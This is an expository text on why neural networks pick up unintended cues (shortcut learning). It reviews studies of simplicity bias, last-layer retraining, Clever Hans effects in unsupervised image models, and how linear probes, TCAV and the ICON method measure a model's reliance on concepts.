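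Detecting this feedback requires information about how the labels arose. A video platform could show some videos at random for a while and measure how long people watch them. It could also compare successive versions of its model, as Hardt's two-step method does, but someone with only the current version can't do this. Hospitals have fewer options because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data usually isn't ethical.

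Asthma is a reasonable input for a pneumonia model, so a list of the model's inputs would not have raised concern. The researchers noticed the problem because the model had learned a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk, and they knew from medicine that it should raise it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how long people would have watched video B if the platform had never promoted it.

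## Why training takes up the unintended cue

An unintended cue does harm only if training makes the model rely on it. In the earlier example of scans with a technician's mark, the data was at fault because the most accurate rule used the mark. But networks sometimes rely on an unintended cue even when the same data contains a better one, so the data can't fully explain those cases.

### An easy cue and a better one

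Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built datasets in which they could set the strength of each cue. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 entries carried an easy cue, which a network can extract with a single weighted sum, and the other 16 carried a hard cue, which requires an exclusive-or (XOR). The XOR of two values is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so neither value alone predicts the result.

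Hermann and Lampinen trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples that contained an easy cue and a hard cue. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time in every condition, while the easy cue's match rate varied from 50%, or chance, to 100%. The researchers measured reliance on each cue with test data in which the other cue did not predict the label.

When the easy cue was nearly useless, the networks relied on the hard one. As the easy cue improved, they switched to it before it became the more accurate of the two. They already relied more on the easy cue when it was right 80% of the time, although the hard cue was right 90% of the time. They were able to learn the hard cue, since they had done so when the easy one was nearly useless.

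Hermann and Lampinen also trained separate classifiers to recover each cue from the network's last hidden layer. The classifiers recovered the easy cue fairly well even when that cue predicted nothing. They recovered the hard cue reliably only from networks that relied on it, and more flexible classifiers did little better. Classifiers could still recover single entries from the hard half with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept much of the information needed for the XOR without computing it.

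The small number of examples may explain part of this. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. The best rule is the one with the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to state the rule and to record the labels given the rule's predictions.

An easy cue that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits per label to record, and a hard cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47, so the hard cue saves 0.25 bits per example. If its rule takes 100 bits more to state than the easy rule, the savings exceed those extra bits only after about 400 examples, so with 256 examples the easy cue gives the shorter description. If the easy cue is right only half the time, the hard cue saves 0.53 bits per example and gives the shorter description after about 190 examples. The figure of 100 bits is invented, but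 with it an ideal compressor trained on 256 examples would switch from the easy cue to the hard one, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks did.

Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks, when given more training data, moved through the same sequence of rules as such compressors. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut, but it can also do harm by making a complicated, unreliable cue worth learning.

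The amount of data can't explain which of two equally predictive cues a network takes up. Hermann and Lampinen studied this with pictures of shapes in various colours and textures. Even before training, a classifier could recover all three properties from the upper layers of two standard image networks, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. When two properties each predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented one much better than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. The less well represented property was sometimes harder to recover than it had been before training.

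Since both properties were equally good evidence, the preference must have come largely from the network and the way it received the pictures. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which cues it will use. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes related work that found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights and traced it to the activation functions, the non-linear steps inside each layer. The training procedure also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks are more robust to spurious correlations if training changes the weights by larger amounts at each step.

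People also tend to learn the simple rule first. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a rule with exceptions. When the examples were in no special order, participants typically followed the rule alone before they learned the exceptions. This bias was much weaker when they worked through a simple-to-complex curriculum. The bias is often useful. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns large forecasting models, credits it with helping models generalise and avoid overfitting. A learner with no preference for simple rules would have little reason to choose a sensible rule over one that memorises the examples.

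### How the easy cue holds back the hard one

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this competition develops in a simple case. Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so the intended cue is again an XOR. The third entry is the unintended cue, which agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

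The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. At each step, SGD takes a batch of examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Earlier proofs often assumed a simplified network or layers trained one at a time, but LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed ordinary training of both layers together.

The first two entries average zero in both classes, and only the third has a different average in each. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then relationships between pairs of inputs, and then more complex patterns. The XOR network follows this order. Its weights on both cues grow exponentially at first, but the unintended cue has a head start of roughly the square root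 of d, the number of entries, which is a factor of about 100 when d is 10,000.

The unintended cue then begins to slow the learning of the intended one. An example's influence on the next training step is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once the third entry has made the network confident and correct on most examples, those examples hardly affect the weights, though they would also have taught the network the XOR. Only the few exceptions still have a strong influence.

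LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if training lasts about as long as the network would need to learn the XOR without the unintended cue, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions as d grows. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. It covers only that length of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the XOR with longer training.

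If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network may learn the XOR later. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified version with a single hidden unit, in which the weight on the unintended cue stops growing when the network's confidence in the cue equals the cue's true reliability. If 10% of examples are exceptions, this happens when the network gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%. The total influence of the ordinary examples is then 0.09 (90% of the data, each with an influence of 0.1), which balances the exceptions' total of 0.09 (10% of the data, each with an influence of 0.9).

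For the unintended cue, these influences point in opposite directions and cancel. The intended cue is right in both kinds of example, so for it they add up to 0.18, and its weight keeps growing. In general, its growth rate is

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

The logarithm comes from the unit's output weight, which grew along with the weight on the unintended cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for when the intended cue overtakes the unintended one. The table shows the results for a network whose weight on the intended cue starts at 0.001. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

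| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the intended cue | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

In this simplified version, the unintended cue only delays learning of the intended one, but the delay is long when exceptions are rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open whether the same holds for a full network. Their simulations with 100 entries suggest that it does if exceptions are common enough, since several hidden units learned the XOR after about 500 steps. The network then had separate groups of units for the two cues, and it never fully lost the unintended one.

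*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the start of training from a different mathematical model. The network learns the unintended cue faster if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the unintended and intended features and α measures how often the unintended cue agrees with the label. If they agree 95% of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the unintended cue leads if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the intended one. On balanced data α is 0.5, so the left side is zero and even a very easy cue has no lead.

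The left side multiplies a property of the dataset by the strength of the feature, so the lead depends on both the data and the learner. *Position* raises the possibility that the apparent preference for simplicity comes from the data too. Networks may learn whatever patterns occur most often, and simple patterns may be especially common in nature or in the data people collect. That may partly explain the preference in photographs and text, but it doesn't easily explain why networks favoured colour over shape when both predicted the label perfectly.

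### Learned but underweighted

A network that gives wrong answers because of an unintended cue may still have learned the intended one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is common. They trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

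Each network was scored on worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. The same networks were then tested on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures with the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
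| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds against the wrong background, and it did worse than guessing on its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the other networks did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a full picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh the network's response to the bird.

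These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they might have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom picture came from a pair that was harder to tell apart, either 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The bottom picture always determined the label, and the top picture agreed with that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

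Retraining the last layer can show whether such a network has learned the bottom picture. This layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Researchers freeze everything below it and fit new weights on balanced data. If the cue is represented in a usable form but had too little weight, the new weights can let it determine the answer. If training kept the network from representing the cue in a usable form, new weights can't restore it. A network trained on the bottom picture alone gives an upper limit for comparison. An untrained network is also a useful comparison, because Hermann and Lampinen could recover colours and shapes from networks before any training.

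When the top picture agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, retraining brought worst-group accuracy almost to the upper limit for all three pairs. At 100%, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero, and retraining gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes but not for the cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the intended cue is recoverable if the data contains some exceptions, or if the cue isn't too much harder than the unintended one.

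*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes even the case of the cars and trucks. It re-examines the version with perfect correlation, where earlier researchers had found that changing or replacing the vehicle did not affect the networks' predictions. It isolates the strongest components of what the networks had learned and finds that the networks generally did respond to the vehicle. A network could respond to the vehicle in these components and still ignore it in its predictions.

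Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment is harder to reconcile with Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion. Although the easy cue was wrong for a fifth of the examples, the hard cue was still not recoverable. But a fifth of the 256 examples is only about 51, few enough for a network to memorise. The hard cue was also wrong 10% of the time, whereas the bottom picture in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment was always right. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

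In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to evaluate representations on several image and text problems. Building on that analysis, they reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on hair colour in CelebA's celebrity photographs, and 50% on a satellite image benchmark, all higher than the best results other researchers had reported.

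Researchers then noticed that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, a side effect of long training in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same representation. Because most examples in a class are ordinary, the representations of the exceptions would come to resemble theirs. Representations of data the network hadn't seen would not have collapsed, so a last layer fitted to them might avoid the unintended cue.

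Their measurements didn't support this. The representations had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The theory also required the new last layer to approach the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, but the layer had not reached that boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of the original training data and the retraining data separately, making exceptions between 5% and 100% as common as ordinary examples. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the networks without retraining all the data that the others used across both stages. Retraining clearly helped only when its data was better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when its data was worse balanced. Methods that had seemed to work without balanced data had balanced it indirectly. One of them, for example,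 gives more weight to examples that the first network got wrong, many of which are exceptions.

Retraining only the last layer on data with a given balance also gave a worst-group accuracy very close to that of a whole network trained at that balance. If the unbalanced data had badly damaged the representation, the whole network should have done much better. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the intended cues but gave them too little weight. However, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet or large text collections, so the result may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

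The training method also affected the results. Researchers can balance two classes by discarding surplus examples from the larger class or by giving more weight to examples from the smaller one. On CelebA, whole networks did much worse with weighting than with discarding. Retraining only the last layer, with the classes balanced, brought them back to about the level reached with discarding. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network's parameters change during training, because the class proportions don't explain it.

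### Representations learned without labels

Many developers now build a classifier by adding a small task-specific one to a model that someone else has already trained. That model has usually learned its representation from a large collection of images or text without labels for any particular task, a method called unsupervised learning. A flaw in the shared representation can spread to every classifier built on it.

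Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws in several widely used image models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work. They started with PubMedCLIP, a version of the general model CLIP further trained on medical images and their captions.

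Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between images because a network trained without task labels produces no diagnosis to explain. They measured the similarity of two images by multiplying each number in the first image's representation by the corresponding number in the second's and adding the products. They then used a method called BiLRP to divide this total among pairs of image parts, one from each image.

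BiLRP is based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with one number in the representation and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's value among the units below in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for both images, multiplies the two sets of contributions, and adds up the results for all the numbers in the representation.

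For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers and each X-ray has only two parts, a printed caption and the lungs. In one X-ray, the first number is 4, with 3 from the caption and 1 from the lungs, and the second number is 2, all from the lungs. In the other, the first number is 5, with 4 from the caption and 1 from the lungs, and the second is 1, all from the lungs. The similarity is 4 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 22, which BiLRP divides as follows.

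| | Caption of second X-ray | Lungs of second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of first X-ray | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Lungs of first X-ray | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 |

The four entries add up to 22, and more than half of the similarity comes from the two captions. Real images have too many pixel pairs to display, so Kauffmann and colleagues grouped pixels into patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most.

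Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. The X-rays came from a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection with no COVID cases and a smaller GitHub collection that included patients with and without COVID.

The classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID in 10 of the 25 patients who didn't have it. That is a false positive rate of 40%, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

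They then used BiLRP to test whether the problem came from PubMedCLIP. For pairs of X-rays from COVID patients, the similarity PubMedCLIP found came from text printed on both images. A classifier that relies on such text would struggle to tell the COVID patients in the GitHub collection from the other patients there, which would explain the false positives.

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined CLIP itself, which learns to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and two models that learn from images alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. Both learn to give similar representations to two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish.

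BiLRP showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the corner of the picture. All three models matched fish pictures by the people in them and barely responded to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested the classifiers on data in which these cues no longer helped. For trucks, they added a logo to every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The last row shows a network trained with labels from the start.

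| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 percentage points on the trucks, while the other networks lost almost nothing. On the fish, BarlowTwins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR lost 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the network trained with labels. These losses are moderate, and the classifiers still identified most of the fish even though the similarities came mainly from the people.

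### A defect detector that relied on noise

Kauffmann and colleagues found a larger failure in models that inspect factory products. These models train only on pictures of good products and flag a new picture if it looks too different from them. The simplest one, D2Neighbors, scores a new picture by its distance from the most similar training pictures, which it calculates by squaring the differences between corresponding pixels and adding them up. The study used the five product types, out of fifteen in a standard collection, on which D2Neighbors worked well.

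D2Neighbors could only use shrunken pictures, and the original shrinking method left fine-grained noise in them. An LRP analysis showed that much of the score came from real defects, but some came from this noise in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a better method that smooths the picture as it shrinks it. After the switch, D2Neighbors missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. With less noise, every picture was closer to the training pictures, so many defective products no longer scored high enough to trigger an alarm.

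The way a detector measures distance affects how much such noise matters. Suppose that 10,000 background pixels each differ by 0.1 because of noise, and 50 pixels differ by 1 because of a scratch. If the detector adds up the differences, the noise contributes 1,000 and the scratch 50. If it squares them first, the noise contributes 100 and the scratch still contributes 50. If it raises them to the fourth power, the noise contributes 1 and the scratch 50.

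The experimental results followed this order. Kauffmann and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of defects a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). When the shrinking method changed, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with plain differences, from 0.92 to 0.80 with squares, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers. For PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a trained network, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

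### Whether the learner matters more than the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these failures arise less from the data than from the model and its learning method. Their best evidence comes from the defect detectors. D2Neighbors was trained only on good products, so its training data couldn't contain a correlation between noise and defects. Changing only the distance calculation changed how badly the detector failed. The data still contributed, since the noise came from the method originally used to shrink the images, but the detector's design determined how much that noise affected the score.

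The comparison of CLIP with SimCLR and BarlowTwins is weaker evidence, because the models differ in training data as well as in learning method. CLIP may use printed words because they help it match a picture with its text. SimCLR and BarlowTwins may use people because a person in the middle of a photograph often appears in both of the cropped versions they compare. An experiment could separate the effects of data and method by training models with several methods on the same pictures, or with one method on several collections of pictures.

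The COVID classifier is weak evidence that unsupervised learning makes the problem worse. In its training set, 272 of the 440 GitHub images showed COVID patients and none of the 2,552 NIH images did, so a rule that diagnosed COVID in every GitHub image would have been right for 94% of the training images. PubMedCLIP made printed text easy to use, but because of how the data were collected, anything that identified an image's source was a good predictor. Kauffmann and colleagues also had no network trained with labels on the same X-rays for comparison, so the 40% false positive rate doesn't show that unsupervised learning increased the errors.

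They argue for repairing the shared model rather than each classifier built on it. When they removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. Blurring the pictures before inspection let D2Neighbors keep an F1 score of 0.93 after the method of shrinking them changed. Repairing CLIP means that people who build truck classifiers on it don't each have to discover the problem with logos. But someone using CLIP to read street signs would need the features that the repair removed.

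## Encoded in a representation versus used for a decision

The networks Kirichenko and colleagues studied had learned to recognise birds, but they gave the bird too little weight, and the background often determined their answers. An unintended cue can likewise be clearly present in a representation but hardly affect the model's decisions. Many checks for unintended evidence begin by looking for the cue in a representation, and people often take a positive result as proof that the model relies on it.

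### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a representation. Suppose an auditor wants to test a pneumonia network for the technician's mark from the earlier example. The auditor runs scans with and without the mark through the network and records each scan's representation r at one layer. The network itself stays fixed. The auditor then fits weights w and a constant b so that

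P(mark) = σ(w · r + b)

is close to 1 for scans with the mark and close to 0 for the others. The function σ converts any number into a probability. If the probe also does well on new scans, the mark is encoded in that layer.

A network doesn't necessarily use everything its representation contains, so decoding the mark with a probe isn't enough to show that the network relies on it. Suppose the last layer before the output contains only two numbers. The first, r₁, is +1 if the lung has a shadow and −1 if it doesn't. The second, r₂, is +1 if the scan has the mark and −1 if it doesn't. The network's score for pneumonia is 3r₁. A probe can read the mark from r₂ with 100% accuracy, but adding or removing the mark never changes the score.

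Networks often contain information they don't use. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) extended Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with lists of 32 zeros and ones. Before any training, a linear classifier could recover the easy cue from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings in trained networks. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes recovered properties irrelevant to the task, and Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from a network's representation often left its predictions unchanged.

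A probe that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds, at least at the last hidden layer. The output score is usually a weighted sum of that layer's representation, so the output weights can serve as a probe. If the mark changes the average score on balanced data, those weights can distinguish marked from unmarked scans better than chance. A well-trained probe that stays at chance on plenty of balanced data is therefore good evidence that the mark has little average effect. The probe could still miss a mark that raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount.

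A failed linear probe proves much less at earlier layers, because later layers can decode information non-linearly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the hidden information, but no simple probe could read it. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and trained networks probably use much simpler codes.

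### How a correlated concept fools a probe

A probe can also succeed when the representation contains nothing about the cue itself. Suppose the network has only r₁, the number for the shadow. In the auditor's scans, 90% of patients with a shadow have the mark, as do 10% of patients without one. A probe that guesses "mark" whenever r₁ is +1 is right 90% of the time. On balanced scans, where the mark and the shadow are unrelated, the same procedure is right 50% of the time. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the auditor's choice of scans.

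Many variables in medical data are correlated, including age, income, employment and blood pressure, so if a brain-scan network responds to age, probes will find traces of the others. Rane and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias in statistics, where a regression attributes the effect of an omitted variable to one that is included.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

Researchers developed concept vectors partly to include the model's output in the test. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their representations at one layer. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. About 30 pictures from a search engine can be enough.

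They then measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes if the representation moves slightly in that direction. If h(r) is the class's score before the network converts it into a probability, the sensitivity for input x is

S(x) = ∇h(r(x)) · v.

This is the slope of the score along v. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", summarises the slopes for a whole class:

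TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class).

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that moving the representation slightly towards "striped" would raise the network's zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Because TCAV counts only the sign of each slope, a concept that raises the network's score for every picture by a negligible amount gets a TCAV score of 1.

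In the two-number example, the correct concept vector for the mark is (0, 1). The pneumonia score, 3r₁, doesn't change in that direction, so its slope is zero. TCAV can separate encoding from reliance if the concept vector is correct.

But correlated data can tilt the concept vector. Suppose r₂ is a noisy reading of the mark, equal to +1 or −1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. As before, 90% of the marked scans and 10% of the unmarked scans have a shadow. The best classifier for the mark then uses both numbers, because the shadow helps when r₂ is unclear. Its weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on the shadow and 2 on r₂, so the concept vector is (0.74, 0.67). The slope of the pneumonia score in that direction is 3 × 0.74 = 2.2 for every scan, so the TCAV score for the mark is 1, even though the network does not use the mark.

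Kim and colleagues include a significance test because even a random set of pictures produces some concept vector. They typically repeat the procedure with 500 different random comparison sets and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test rejects meaningless concepts, but it wouldn't reject the mark. If the mark is correlated with the shadow in every repetition, the score will be 1 every time and the result will look very reliable. Choosing marked and unmarked examples that have shadows equally often is a better protection, but the auditor must already suspect the shadow to do this.

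Real concept vectors do pick up correlated features of this kind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits. Rane and colleagues describe a study by Erogullari and colleagues that used celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches.

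### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues argue that these errors come from testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations across inputs each one explains.

The auditor needs a set of inputs with a value for every concept, such as each patient's sex, income and scanner settings, plus the outcome the model is supposed to predict. ICON first rescales every concept and activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

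It then uses partial least squares, a statistical method for finding what two large tables have in common. If H is the table of activations and C the table of concepts and outcome, the method finds lists of weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

Cov(Hu, Cv).

Hu is a weighted mixture of activations and Cv is a weighted mixture of concepts. For example, the first concept mixture might be mostly sex, with smaller weights on income and body mass. ICON subtracts from each table the part its mixture explains, then finds the next pair, and stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The activation mixtures are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added.

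Next, ICON divides each activation mixture's variance among the concepts. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in the matching concept mixture and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it didn't explain. A concept's importance is

I_k = Σ s_i q_ik,

where s_i is the share of the layer's variance in mixture i, and q_ik is the extra fraction of that mixture that concept k explains. Whatever remains after adding up all the concepts and the outcome is the unexplained share. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so auditors can compare layers of different sizes.

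The order matters because correlated concepts explain some of the same variance, and the data alone can't determine which to credit for it. Suppose sex and income have a correlation of 0.6, and sex on its own explains 55% of the variance in an activation mixture in each of two networks. Income has no effect of its own in the first network, while in the second both have effects, with regression coefficients of 0.5 for sex and 0.4 for income. The table shows how four rules would divide the credit.

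| Rule | Sex, if income has no effect | Income, if it has no effect | Sex, if both have an effect | Income, if both have an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 55% | 20% | 55% | 49% |
| Only what a concept adds to all the others (partial R²) | 35% | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| Average over all orders (Shapley R²) | 45% | 10% | 35% | 30% |
| Strongest concept first (ICON) | 55% | 0% | 55% | 10% |

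ICON's rule is exactly right if income has no effect. If it does, ICON gives income less than a fifth of the credit it gives sex, though income's coefficient is four-fifths as large. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms, but it can understate a real shortcut that correlates with a stronger variable. That variable can be the outcome. If a model uses both the lung and a mark that nearly always matches the diagnosis, ICON may attribute most of the mark's effect to the diagnosis.

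### ICON in simulated images

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on networks for which they knew the right answer. They generated small images of coloured shapes, each with a yes/no outcome, and 100 concepts that the methods could score. Two concepts were confounders that affected both the image and the outcome, and 13 affected only the image. The other 85 did not affect the image, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of them correlated with a concept that did.

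They trained 90 networks and measured each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing that concept in the simulation. They gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They then rescaled the importances to add up to 1 and calculated the error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the truth, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

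The seven rival methods were linear probes, two kinds of concept vector, the three R² rules in the table above and standardised regression coefficients.

| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Correlated concepts explain much of ICON's advantage in the hidden layers. When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a truly influential one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON also needed less data. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 images to reach the same error one layer before the output.

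The comparison favours methods that measure variance, because the true importance is a share of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of probes and concept vectors are on a different scale, which accounts for part of those methods' error.

That true importance is also a poor measure of reliance in the hidden layers. Two layers before the output, concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72% to 84% of it, compared with 1% or 2% at the output. Even a perfect ICON score at the earlier layer would therefore have reflected mostly unused information. A share of variance comes closest to measuring reliance at the output, where an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON.

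### A microscope in skin-cancer images

Rane and colleagues then used about 24,500 photographs of skin conditions, from which they had removed every picture showing the edge of a microscope lens. They made several versions of this dataset, pasting an artificial lens edge into anywhere from 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and trained a separate network on each version.

ICON's importance scores tracked how much the networks had learned from the artifact. The audit used the same test pictures for all ten networks, and in these pictures the artifact had a correlation of 0.30 with melanoma. The importance ICON assigned to the artifact at the output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network trained with the most artifacts. These percentages are shares of the importance assigned to nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, excluding the unexplained share.

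The clean network had never seen the artifact in training, so it could also be used to test for false alarms. Rane and colleagues audited it with nine sets of images in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% importance in the last two layers for all nine sets. The importance given by the probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%, even though the network was the same throughout.

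They also added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to pictures that already contained the microscope artifact, and audited a network that had learned to use the microscope. ICON again stayed below 1%. One kind of concept vector gave about 9%, and Kim and colleagues' concept vectors ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of pictures.

These tests treat the correct importance as zero because the networks could not have learned the artifact. That assumption is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but a network can also react to something unfamiliar. For example, a dark ring might hide part of a mole and change the diagnosis. The tests could have measured reliance directly by pasting the artifact into the test pictures and recording how much each network's output changed.

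The early layers encoded the microscope in both the clean network and one trained with the artifact in 40% of its melanoma pictures, as one would expect of something visible in the image. In later layers, the microscope faded in the clean network but remained important all the way to the output in the other.

### Sex in a binge-drinking model

In real medical data, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That slight improvement could reflect alcohol's effect on the brain.

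Of the 30 concepts and the outcome tested with ICON, sex explained the most variance in the output. After accounting for sex, binge drinking explained almost no additional variance. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to body mass, past addiction and binge drinking as well, so its result left open whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

To check, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two-thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. In the first sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both sexes and both drinking groups are roughly equal in size, predicting from sex alone would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the original network was.

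The new network is a different model, so its lower accuracy doesn't directly prove what the first one relied on. Testing the first network on a sex-balanced set would have been a more direct check. Even so, the two results are consistent, and sex also had the greatest importance in a second network design. The remaining 3.3 points are only weak evidence of a real effect of drinking, because the test had only about 1,200 participants.

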